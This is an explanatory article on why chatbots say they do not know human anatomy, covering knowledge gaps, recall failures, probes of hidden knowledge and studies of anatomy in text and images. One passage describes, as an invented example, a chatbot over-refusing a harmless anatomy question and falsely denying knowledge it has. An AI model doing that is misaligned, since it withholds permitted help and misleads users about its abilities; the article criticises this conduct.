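# When a chatbot says it does not know basic human anatomy: missing knowledge or evasive answering

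## What a chatbot's "I don't know" about the body could mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from huge quantities of text and use them to write replies. Anatomy should be easy for these models because textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopaedias repeat the same facts in similar words. Yet a chatbot will sometimes reply that it has no information about a part of the body, or decline to describe it. Sometimes the reply is accurate because the model never learned the fact. In other cases the model did learn it, but something prevented it from giving the fact in its answer. The reply can look the same in either case.

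A blogger who had left a technology company for medical school asked several chatbots about the caval hiatus, the opening in the diaphragm for the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart. LLaMA-70B, a model from Meta, reportedly did not recognise the phrase as a medical term. Claude Instant, a fast and cheap model from Anthropic, put the opening at the wrong level of the spine, and ChatGPT gave the best answer. Best of AI's *claude and llama get basic human anatomy wrong*, an aggregator's undated summary of the blog post, does not give the wording of the question or the number of tries. The models suggest that the test dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. It is also unclear whether LLaMA said it did not know the term or said that no such term exists, which would be false.

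Students are routinely taught this fact. *Diaphragmatic apertures*, an entry in the online radiology reference Radiopaedia, places the opening at T8, the eighth thoracic vertebra, with the oesophagus passing through at T10 and the aorta at T12. Students remember the levels by counting letters ("vena cava" has eight) or with the phrase "I 8 10 eggs at 12", which Radiopaedia's *diaphragmatic apertures mnemonic* explains. The name is also commonly taught. *Abdominal Walls*, a dissection guide from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has students find the "caval hiatus, or opening" and give its level. But references differ on both the name and the level. An annotated image on Radiopaedia uses "vena caval opening", while *Vena caval foramen* (Jones, Weerakkody and Hacking, 2009) uses "foramen" and puts the level at T8–9. A strict marker could therefore fail a chatbot for an answer that a respectable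 reference supports.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Whatever the model retains about the diaphragm is in those weights. This stored knowledge is separate from information in the user's message or anything the model looks up.

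Whether a model knows a fact depends a good deal on how often its training text repeats it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed that a pretrained model's error rate in writing true statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model has no way to sort the ones that its training text barely covers. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays. The level of the caval hiatus, T8, is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, but textbooks repeat it often. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect gaps in rarely covered anatomy, such as variant muscles and minor ligaments, and much less reason to expect a model not to know the level of the caval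 hiatus.

In post-training, developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of its replies. This shapes how readily it answers, how often it hedges and what it declines. These habits may not match what the model has stored. For instance, human raters prefer replies that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on such ratings among the sources of confident falsehoods.

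Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise equal model that admits uncertainty. If they are right, Claude Instant's wrong level is a more ordinary failure than a claim not to know, because the scoring favors guessing.

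Answers also vary from one try to the next. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Such varied answers suggest guessing, though a model can also repeat the same mistake every time. The caval hiatus test may have involved only one try, which can't show whether the model would usually give the same answer.

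A chatbot's answer can depend on the product built around the model. The company that runs the product usually puts hidden instructions ahead of the user's message, so a medical publisher's chatbot and a children's homework app can run on the same model and treat a question about the testes differently. The product may also search the web. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these tools, noted that Claude's app would fetch the content of any link a user pasted into the chat. If a chatbot looks up T8, its answer is not evidence of the model's stored knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reported that none of the models they asked about a dissertation title had searched the web.

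Some products add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block or redirect them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the wider strategy as defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that less depends on any single one. A refusal may therefore come from the classifier and not reflect what the chatbot knows about anatomy.

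### What it means for a model to know a fact

People disagree about whether any of this counts as knowing. For *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not at present know things, and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, the figures were 31% and 34%.

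Whether a model knows something depends largely on the definition of knowledge. In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition, which rules out beliefs that contradict the fact, but it does under a practical definition, which requires only beliefs that mostly lead to correct predictions.

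A working definition of knowledge is enough to judge a chatbot's claim of ignorance, provided that it refers only to what the model does under test. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a very loose definition, under which a model masters a fact if it answers the corresponding question correctly. This counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picked at random among the twelve thoracic vertebrae would correctly answer a question whose answer is T8 about one time in twelve.

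Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a stricter standard. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked a model each question about them eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade for the question is *c* / (*c* + *i*), and the model passes with a grade above one half. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one task that imitates the original text, such as finishing the sentence in which the fact appeared. It *knows* the fact only if it passes all four plain questions, two in each direction. For the caval hiatus, the model would have to answer both "At what vertebral level is the caval hiatus?" and "Which major opening of the diaphragm lies at T8?", each in two wordings.

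This scoring leaves out unattempted answers, so a model that said "T8" once and "I don't know" seven times would get a perfect grade. This had little effect on Calderon and colleagues' results, because fewer than 5% of the responses they collected were unattempted, unverifiable or only partly right, but a study of chatbots' claims of ignorance has to count unattempted answers.

A workable definition for anatomy is that a model knows a fact if it reliably gives or recognises the right answer when asked in different fair ways. Recognition counts because a model that repeatedly picks T8 from a list, even when the list is shuffled each time, has evidently retained something. This is more generous than the standard of Calderon and colleagues, who measured recognition separately. A fair question does not give the answer away and is not so garbled that a medical student would struggle to understand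 it. Web search is not allowed, because the test is of what the model has stored.

### Five explanations of a claimed ignorance

In one test, Carlini (2024) asked Claude for the hidden dimension of LLaMA-2 70B, a number that describes the size of that model's internal layers, and checked the reply for the figure 8192. Claude replied that it did not have the information and added that developers usually do not disclose such details. Because the same process produced both sentences, the added reason is not independent support for the denial.

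A chatbot's "I don't know" in reply to an anatomy question has five main explanations. The example given with each is invented.

The simplest explanation is a knowledge gap, meaning the model does not store the fact in any form that a fair test can reveal. A small model might retain nothing about the sternalis, a strip of muscle that runs over the front of the chest in a minority of people. If so, its "I don't know" is true and better than a guess.

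In a recall failure, the model has stored a fact but does not produce it when asked. Suppose a model can complete a textbook sentence saying that the stapedius, a tiny muscle in the middle ear, attaches to the stirrup bone. When asked which muscle attaches to the stirrup bone, it answers that it has no information. Calderon and colleagues found recall failures even in the strongest models they tested, which had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first.

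The wording of a question can also cause the problem. Prompt sensitivity means that a model's answer changes with the wording or format of a question even though the meaning stays the same. For example, the caval hiatus has several names, and a model might answer "I don't know" when asked about the "caval hiatus" but then give T8 for the "vena caval foramen". The line between prompt sensitivity and recall failure is blurry. It seems most useful to call it prompt sensitivity when a plain rewording restores the answer, and recall failure when plain questions keep failing and the model needs the original context, a list of options or time to reason.

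*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on the limits of what models know, sorts facts into three groups: those a model gets right under every tested wording, those it gets right under only some wordings, and those it gets right under none. Only facts in the last group are missing from the model. Nobody can try every wording, so a tester cannot fully prove that a fact is missing, but each fair question the model fails to answer correctly makes a gap more likely.

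An "I don't know" could also be a mistaken abstention. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is, or presents itself as, unsure or uninformed, and the abstention is mistaken if the model has the fact. For example, a chatbot might say it does not know how many bones make up the wrist, yet pick eight every time from a list of numbers. It has the fact, but its estimate of its own knowledge is wrong.

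A chatbot may also give a rule-based refusal, which means it declines to answer because of a content policy, whether or not it has the knowledge. For example, a chatbot on a school platform might refuse to name the parts of the vulva because its instructions forbid sexual content. Researchers call it an over-refusal when the question is harmless, as this one is. Saying "I can't discuss that here" would at least be honest. If the chatbot says it has no information about the vulva, it has made a false denial, which is a claim of ignorance by a model that has the knowledge. The wrist example is also a false denial, even though no rule caused it, so the term doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

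These causes can combine. Weak recall of a fact may lead the model to abstain, and unusual wording may trigger a classifier. For LLaMA-70B and the caval hiatus, a rule is the least likely cause, since it is hard to see what content policy a question about the diaphragm would violate. The other four remain possible. Telling them apart would require repeating the question, using other names for the opening, and offering a list of vertebral levels to choose from.

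### Who needs to know which it was

The best next step for a user depends on the cause. If the wording caused the failure, using another name for the structure may be enough. If the model failed to recall something it had learned, asking it to reason before answering can help. Neither will help if the model lacks the knowledge, and pressing it may make things worse, because a model whose training favoured guessing can replace a truthful "I don't know" with a plausible guess. An anatomy atlas is safer, and it is also quicker than disputing a refusal caused by a content rule.

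People who test and compare chatbots have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 anatomy questions correctly, gets 10 wrong, and declines 20. Its score is 70% if refusals count as ignorance and 87.5% if they are left out. The first figure could understate what the chatbot knows if a content filter blocked 20 questions it could have answered, and the second could overstate it if the chatbot declined the 20 questions it found hardest.

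The developer's remedies differ most, both in kind and in cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger model or broader training data when the model never encoded the facts, and reasoning before answering or changes to post-training when it fails to recall them. For prompt-sensitive facts, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* points to better prompts. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know", which should reduce confident guessing but would not by itself help a model that already abstains too often, and might make it abstain more. When a rule causes the refusal, the developer has to change the policy, the instructions or the classifier, because adding anatomy to the training data would not remove the rule.

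## What language models know about anatomy, in text and in images

Adding anatomy to the training data helps only if the model does not already know it. Judging by their scores on written exams, strong models already know most of what an anatomy textbook contains. They do much worse with images of the body, though often for reasons that have little to do with missing facts.

### Written examination questions

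In May 2025 two doctors at a training hospital in İzmir, Turkey, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 on 175 multiple-choice questions about the anatomy of bones, joints and muscles. The questions came from Radiopaedia's open question bank; 93 were text only and 82 came with an image, usually an X-ray or a scan. A radiologist who specialises in bones and joints and two radiologists in training answered the same questions under exam conditions.

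| | Text only (93 questions) | With an image (82 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 88.2% | 48.8% |
| Grok 3 | 86.0% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.3% | 39.0% |
| Specialist radiologist | 74.2% | 85.4% |
| Senior trainee | 64.5% | 81.7% |
| Junior trainee | 55.9% | 79.3% |

All three chatbots beat all three doctors on text, although only the leads of ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 over the two trainees were statistically significant. On images, every doctor beat every chatbot. The text and image questions were different, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the chatbots' weaker results on images, because the doctors found the image questions easier.

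Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among *n* options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. The questions had four to six options, so ChatGPT-4o's score of 88.2% on text corresponds to knowing about 84–86% of the answers, and its 48.8% on images to knowing about 32–39%. This correction is rough because a model can often rule out an option or two, and because the question bank is public, so the models' training data may have included some of the questions.

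The doctors also told the chatbots to answer every question. This format, called forced choice, is good for finding out what a model can recognise, because the model is not allowed to answer "I don't know". For the same reason, the scores cannot show how often the chatbots would have said they did not know if the instructions had allowed it.

Later models do better still. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical examination, with Gemini highest at 97.2%. That examination covers all of medicine, not just anatomy. For subjects closer to anatomy, *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* (Sivri, Ozden and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which GPT-4o scored 89.7% and Claude 87.5% on embryology questions, and five models averaged 91.1%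 on histology, the study of tissues under the microscope. ChatGPT also answered all 23 questions correctly in a small set on anatomy. In other comparisons, ChatGPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek have all scored above 95% on multiple-choice anatomy questions.

Strong models therefore get close to full marks on the kind of written anatomy questions set for students. Their remaining errors are hard to interpret because some of the questions may be faulty. In İzmir, there were four questions that none of the three doctors or three chatbots answered correctly, which could mean that the questions were very hard or that the official answers were wrong.

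These scores come from large commercial models. Small or old models may lack anatomical knowledge that GPT-5 has. The older LLaMA-70B, for example, reportedly did not recognise the caval hiatus.

### Facts that people rarely write down

Examinations test what textbooks state, but much of what people know about bodies is too obvious to print. People rarely write that a neighbour has two elbows, for example. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this problem reporting bias, meaning that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how common it is. The large text collections they examined mention people murdering more often than exhaling. They also mention heads and eyes far more often than kidneys or gallbladders, although nearly everyone has all of them. A program that used these counts to estimate how common each body part is would estimate that few people have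 a gallbladder.

Early language models could get basic anatomy wrong. In 2020, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues built NumerSense, a test in which a model fills in a missing number word in a sentence about, for example, how many legs a bird has. BERT and RoBERTa, two leading models of the time, did far worse than people, and the paper's title quotes the answer that birds have four legs.

Later models have largely overcome this problem, at least for counts. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models 66 ordinary pictures, including pictures of animals, and asked them to identify what they saw and count its parts. All five answered every question correctly. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, asked 16 models similar counting questions, and the models answered 91.6% correctly on average. Although both groups used images,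 a model that recognizes a puma can answer from memory alone that it has four legs. High scores on ordinary pictures are therefore a sign that the models have learned the usual counts.

Basic anatomy is more likely to be written down than other everyday knowledge, because textbooks state even obvious facts. Biology courses teach that the heart has four chambers, for example, which most writers would have no reason to mention.

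Models may be more likely to get spatial relations wrong. A hundred structures make 4,950 pairs, and no book lists which structure in each pair is higher, further left or closer to the skin. A model has to infer most of these relations from what it retains about each structure separately. Iyad Sultan, who was building a system of language models to stage cancers, complained in *Can we train AI models to understand the Human Anatomy?* that the models kept confusing what lies above the diaphragm with what lies below it. This mistake matters because the stage of a lymphoma depends partly on whether the disease is on one side of the diaphragm or both. Sultan's post is undated and gives no examples or error counts, so it is only a hint of where models might fail.

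### Rare terms and invented ones

Kalai and colleagues' argument gives reason to expect gaps in models' knowledge of rare anatomy, but there is little direct evidence of them. *A Cadaveric Study of the Hypoglossal Nerve Landmarks* compares dissections of the nerve that moves the tongue with ChatGPT's advice on how to find it during surgery. ChatGPT described the major landmarks accurately but left out some lesser-known triangles, small areas of the neck that surgeons use to locate the nerve. In another test, GPT-4 was reliable on muscle attachments and the branching of vessels but made mistakes on detailed variations.

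ChatGPT may be able to describe the triangles even though it omitted them from its answer to a general question. To find out, someone would have to name each triangle and ask for its borders.

A model that has learned a term imprecisely may also confidently produce a wrong one. In the best-known case in anatomy, a research paper that Google published in 2024 included a brain scan report by Med-Gemini, its family of medical models, that described an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia". There is no such structure. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, and the basilar artery runs along the brainstem. Google said the model had learned "basilar", a common mistranscription of "basal", from its training data.

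Med-Gemini supplied a name that doesn't exist, whereas a chatbot that falsely denies knowing the basal ganglia withholds a name it has. The invented name is arguably more dangerous, because a refusal is obvious but a busy doctor can easily overlook a two-letter error.

### Naming parts in pictures

Chatbots also do badly on the kind of practical exam that medical students take with cadavers. For *Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Identifying Anatomical Structures on Cadaveric Images* (2026), Melczewski, Chowaniec and colleagues at Jagiellonian University in Kraków photographed 265 marked structures on cadavers and asked ChatGPT-4o to name them. According to *ChatGPT Took a Cadaver Anatomy Exam and Bombed It Spectacularly*, a summary on the website AIb2.io, the model had up to three attempts at each structure, with feedback after every wrong answer. It named 33 structures (12.5%) on the first attempt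 and 22.26% within three. Sivri and colleagues give the same overall figure.

Accuracy varied widely around this average. ChatGPT-4o named 64.71% of the bones but only 8.82% of the thoracic organs that lay outside the body. A dry bone in a photograph looks much more like its atlas drawing than a preserved lung on a steel table does. A model that learned its anatomy mainly from prose and clean illustrations may never have linked the preserved organ's appearance to the word "lung". Any knowledge ChatGPT-4o lacks here is of what a preserved lung looks like, not of what a lung is.

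Newer models have become better at naming structures on X-rays. Sivri and colleagues took 30 radiographs from an open atlas, coloured and numbered 196 structures on them, and asked three chatbots to name the structures. They ran each chatbot in its normal mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.7% in normal mode and 85.7% in thinking mode, ChatGPT-5 scored 60.7% and 77.6%, and Grok 4 scored 47.4% and 49.5%. Only ChatGPT-5 improved significantly with thinking. Averaged over all the models, scores were highest for the knee (88.9%) and lowest for the neck (45.1%), where many structures overlap on an X-ray.

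The study's review of the wrong answers is more informative than the scores. When the numbered wrist bones were the trapezoid and the capitate, ChatGPT-5 in its normal mode answered with the scaphoid and the lunate, the first two bones students recite when they list the bones of the wrist. It had apparently produced the start of a memorised list instead of examining the picture.

In *Exploring the Boundaries of AI*, Shamith, Kothari and colleagues (2025) recorded an even clearer example with the foot. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o two drawings and an X-ray and asked it to identify the marked structures. It got 3 of 11 right on one drawing, 4 of 7 on the other, and none of 19 on the X-ray. Its answers for the X-ray were still a decent list of the bones of the foot, in almost perfect textbook order from the heel to the toes. Eight of the bones it listed, including the heel bone, exactly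 matched structures numbered on the X-ray, but GPT-4o gave all eight the wrong number.

Results on other image sets fall between these extremes. In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images*, Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about two-thirds of questions correctly. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy* reports scores on 208 image questions: 75.5% for ChatGPT-5.1, 59.6% for Gemini 2.5, 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34.6% for Grok 4. Only 43 of those questions were about surgical anatomy, and the rest were about diseased tissue and radiology. Gemini trailed ChatGPT on this set but led clearly on the X-rays used by Sivri and colleagues, though the two groups tested slightly different versions of ChatGPT. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a chatbot for anatomy.

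Drawing labelled pictures is a separate problem. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) collects pictures that people asked GPT-5 to draw and label. Four of the five labels on a possum were wrong, including a nose label that pointed to a leg and a tail label that pointed to a foot. When asked for a human hand with the palm, thumb, wrist and pointer finger labelled, GPT-5 also drew a good picture with nonsensical labels. When the blogger uploaded an existing picture instead, GPT-5 labelled it acceptably, although one reader objected that it had put a "hand" label on an empty spot.

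These errors are no reason to think that GPT-5 doesn't know where the thumb is. One commenter suggested that the language model has a separate image generator make the drawing, then has to label a picture it did not make. Whatever the mechanism, the errors arise in the step from text to image. The blogger also asked why the system did not politely refuse to make labelled images. In this case, an honest "I can't do that" would have served users better than the answer they got.

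### When the usual anatomy overrides the picture

Some errors with images happen because the model relies on what it knows about anatomy instead of on the image. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,878 CT images, each showing a slice of the abdomen. They flipped and rotated the images at random and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They told the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy. All four models, including GPT-4o, scored around 50%, no better than guessing.

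Wolf and colleagues then rescored the left-or-right answers according to where the organs lie in a normal body. GPT-4o scored 75.7% by this standard, compared with 50.6% when its answers were checked against the image. It could not have got the normal arrangement from slices that had been turned around, so it must have drawn on what it had learned. In a further test, they labelled the organs with letters and replaced the organ names in the question, asking "Is the letter A below the letter B?" GPT-4o then scored over 85%. It could compare positions in the picture, but tended not to when the question named organs whose usual places it knew.

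Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The other two models, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, struggled even when the markers were on a blank white background, so their failure on the scans may have nothing to do with what they know or don't know about anatomy.

Models make the same kind of error when counting limbs. Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 pictured animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The five models that had been perfect on ordinary pictures counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number for the animal. People count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, helped very little.

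A model that had never learned how many legs a puma has could not make this mistake, because it would have only the picture to go on. These errors are therefore evidence of knowledge, though they can look like ignorance to a user who uploads a photograph and gets a plainly wrong answer.

The problem is smaller in newer models but has not gone away. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with the wrong number of ears, legs, wheels or similar parts. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count for about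 two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of those with a part added.

Removing the animal's name from the question made almost no difference in this test, whereas removing the organs' names had made a large difference for GPT-4o. This is probably because a model can recognise a parrot from the picture alone. A grey shape in a rotated CT slice is much harder to recognise, so the model relies more on the name in the question.

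It is unsettled whether the models detect the extra part. Vo and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads out what a model represents internally, on the components that process images. The probe identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the models encoded the number but failed to use it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a less clear result for a hand with six fingers. The researchers traced the internal steps that led one model to answer "5" and found a direct route from the image, through features associated with the number five, to the answer. They found no feature for six along the way, and the model rated "6" no more probable than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. They leave open whether the model failed to register the sixth finger or ignored it. Both results may be right, since they come from different models and pictures.

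Even when models reason in writing, they can still give the usual number of fingers instead of the number in the picture. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures that contradict common sense, includes a person with five fingers on the left hand and six on the right. The question mentioned the possibility of a sixth finger, but one model went over the wording several times and kept repeating that both hands had five.

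All of these pictures are artificial, so the models may be reacting to something odd about edited images. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* by using medical images of real patients. They matched 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys and hearts on the right side of the chest, with 100 images of typical anatomy. Across 25 models, accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 43.9%. The accuracy of three medical students fell from 91.2% to 83.0%, so the rare images were somewhat harder for people too, but not nearly enough to explain the models' results.

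Most of the mistakes again matched textbook anatomy. When a hand had more than five fingers, the models answered five in 74% of cases. When a patient's kidneys had fused into a single organ, they reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. A horseshoe kidney, the most familiar form of fusion, occurs in about one person in 500, so a model that always answered "two" without looking at the scan would be right for almost all ordinary patients but wrong for those whose kidneys have fused. Telling the models that rare anatomy was possible raised most scores by 4 to 14 percentage points, but longer reasoning gave no consistent benefit on the rare cases.

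Mayer and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the models could answer "Unsure". The leading models chose this answer for only 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the rare ones, even though they got most of the rare images wrong.

### Which questions are most likely to meet a real gap

Common facts in text are the least likely to be missing. A strong model that claims not to know how many chambers the heart has almost certainly retains the fact, because models a generation older passed written anatomy exams with scores near 90%. It makes more sense to look for another cause, such as a failure to produce a fact the model has stored.

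Missing knowledge is more plausible in smaller models and for structures that fewer texts mention, so an "I don't know" about a minor ligament or a variant muscle deserves to be taken seriously. The evidence does not show what percentage of these answers reflect missing knowledge, because the studies that looked at rare anatomy mostly recorded what a chatbot left out and did not then ask about it by name.

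Spatial relations probably rank above rare terms as gaps in a model's knowledge, because rare terms appear in print somewhere, while many relations between two organs may not. This placement is less certain than the others. GPT-4o's answers to yes-or-no questions agreed with normal anatomy only 75.7% of the time, but this probably understates what it knew, because Wolf and colleagues had told it to answer from the image. A model can also work out a relation it never read, so a wrong answer may come from bad reasoning rather than a missing fact.

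A real gap in knowledge is most likely with images, when the question is what a structure looks like rather than what it is or does. ChatGPT-4o can presumably describe the lungs at length, yet it could name very few of the chest organs in the Kraków photographs. Chatbots seldom express uncertainty about such images, as the few "Unsure" answers show. If one declines to name a structure in a photograph, the user therefore has good reason to believe that it can't, and to consult an atlas.

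## Facts a model has stored but fails to produce

Most written anatomy exams give a list of answers, so a model only has to recognise the right one. Chatbot users usually don't give a list, so the model has to produce the answer itself. It can fail to do so even when it has stored the fact, much as a person can know a name but be unable to recall it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these failures from missing knowledge by looking inside the model for signs of the fact, and by giving the model enough help to produce it.

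### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Because a model's answers vary between tries, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected many possible answers to each question, scored them all, and measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, *K*, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. *K* is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and random scores would give about 0.5.

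Suppose the question is "At what vertebral level is the caval hiatus?" and the candidate answers are three wordings of the correct answer and four wrong levels. Pairing each correct wording with each wrong level gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Score from the model's output | Score from a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| T10 | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| T8 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
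| The eighth thoracic vertebra | Yes | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| T12 | No | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| L1 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Thoracic vertebra 8 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| T6 | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On the output scores, "T8" scores below T10 but above the other three wrong answers. "The eighth thoracic vertebra" scores above the same three, and "Thoracic vertebra 8" scores above only T6. The correct answers therefore score higher in 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the 12 pairs of correct and wrong answers, so *K* is 7/12, or about 0.58. The model's most likely reply is T10, which is wrong. On the probe's scores, the correct answers score higher in all 12 pairs, so *K* is 1. The researchers call it hidden knowledge when the model's internal activity ranks the answers better than anything in its output does.

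They scored answers from the output in three ways. The first score was the probability that the model would write the answer. This penalises long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the second score corrected for length. For the third, they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of a yes. The internal score came from a probe that read the model's activity after it had processed the question and answer together.

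The researchers tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best of the three output scores, so these models could often confirm an answer they were unlikely to write.

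For example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by Gemma's probability of writing it, in five by Gemma's own judgment of the answers, and in all eight by the probe's scores. Anatomical names could cause similar confusion, since more than one structure can share a word such as "hiatus".

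For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it. A tester who repeats an anatomy question many times and gets only wrong answers therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the fact.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added correct answers that the model had never written, but a real user would have to know those answers already to add them.

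### Whether the probe reads the answer or supplies it

The main objection to this method is that the probe can also learn facts during its own training. If it learned that a certain author wrote a certain book, it would give that answer a high score whether or not the model had stored the fact, so the score could reflect the probe's knowledge rather than the model's.

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They trained the probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that were also in the test. Each marriage answers two questions, since a probe that had learned whom Ann married could also answer whom Ann's husband married. They therefore made sure that nobody named in a training question about marriage was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. The probe was also linear, meaning it only took a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, so it had little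 capacity to work out answers itself.

A probe can also go wrong by learning to detect something other than correctness. If testers make up the wrong answers used in training, the probe may learn to spot text the model would rarely produce, so Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model itself had written. If the right answers come mostly from questions about facts the model has stored, and the wrong ones from questions about facts it hasn't, the probe could learn to recognise familiar topics. The researchers therefore trained it almost entirely on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that they got by making the model's choice of words more random. *K* also helps, because it compares answers to the same question, so the topic is equally familiar for all of them.

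These controls make it unlikely that the probe had memorised the test answers. They do less to rule out that it relied on general clues, such as a tendency for certain kinds of names to be right. The researchers describe possible risks of other training methods but did not test whether these would have changed the results. A successful probe can show that the information is present in the model's activity, but the model may have no way of using it when it writes an answer.

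Applying this method to anatomy would need extra care. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions with a huge number of possible answers and avoided ones about capital cities, for example, because there are only about 200 capitals. There are far fewer vertebrae, so if a probe were trained on questions about vertebral levels, the same few answers would recur in the test, and the probe could score well just by learning which levels come up most often. A fair test would compare the probe with a baseline that uses only how common each answer is.

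### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the original passage, about 116 words on average, cut off just before the answer, and compared its completion with its answers to plain questions. For the caval hiatus, the passage would resemble a page about the diaphragm that stops after "passes through the caval hiatus at the level of". The team avoided probes, partly because researchers still disagree about whether measures of internal activity capture what a model has encoded.

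The test covered 13 models and more than four million graded answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. In GPT-5.2, recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the errors. The Gemma 3 model with one billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. As encoding improved with size, recall failures became more common, peaking at 40% when the models answered without reasoning first. A false "I don't know" from a large model is therefore more likely to be a recall failure than the same reply from a very small one.

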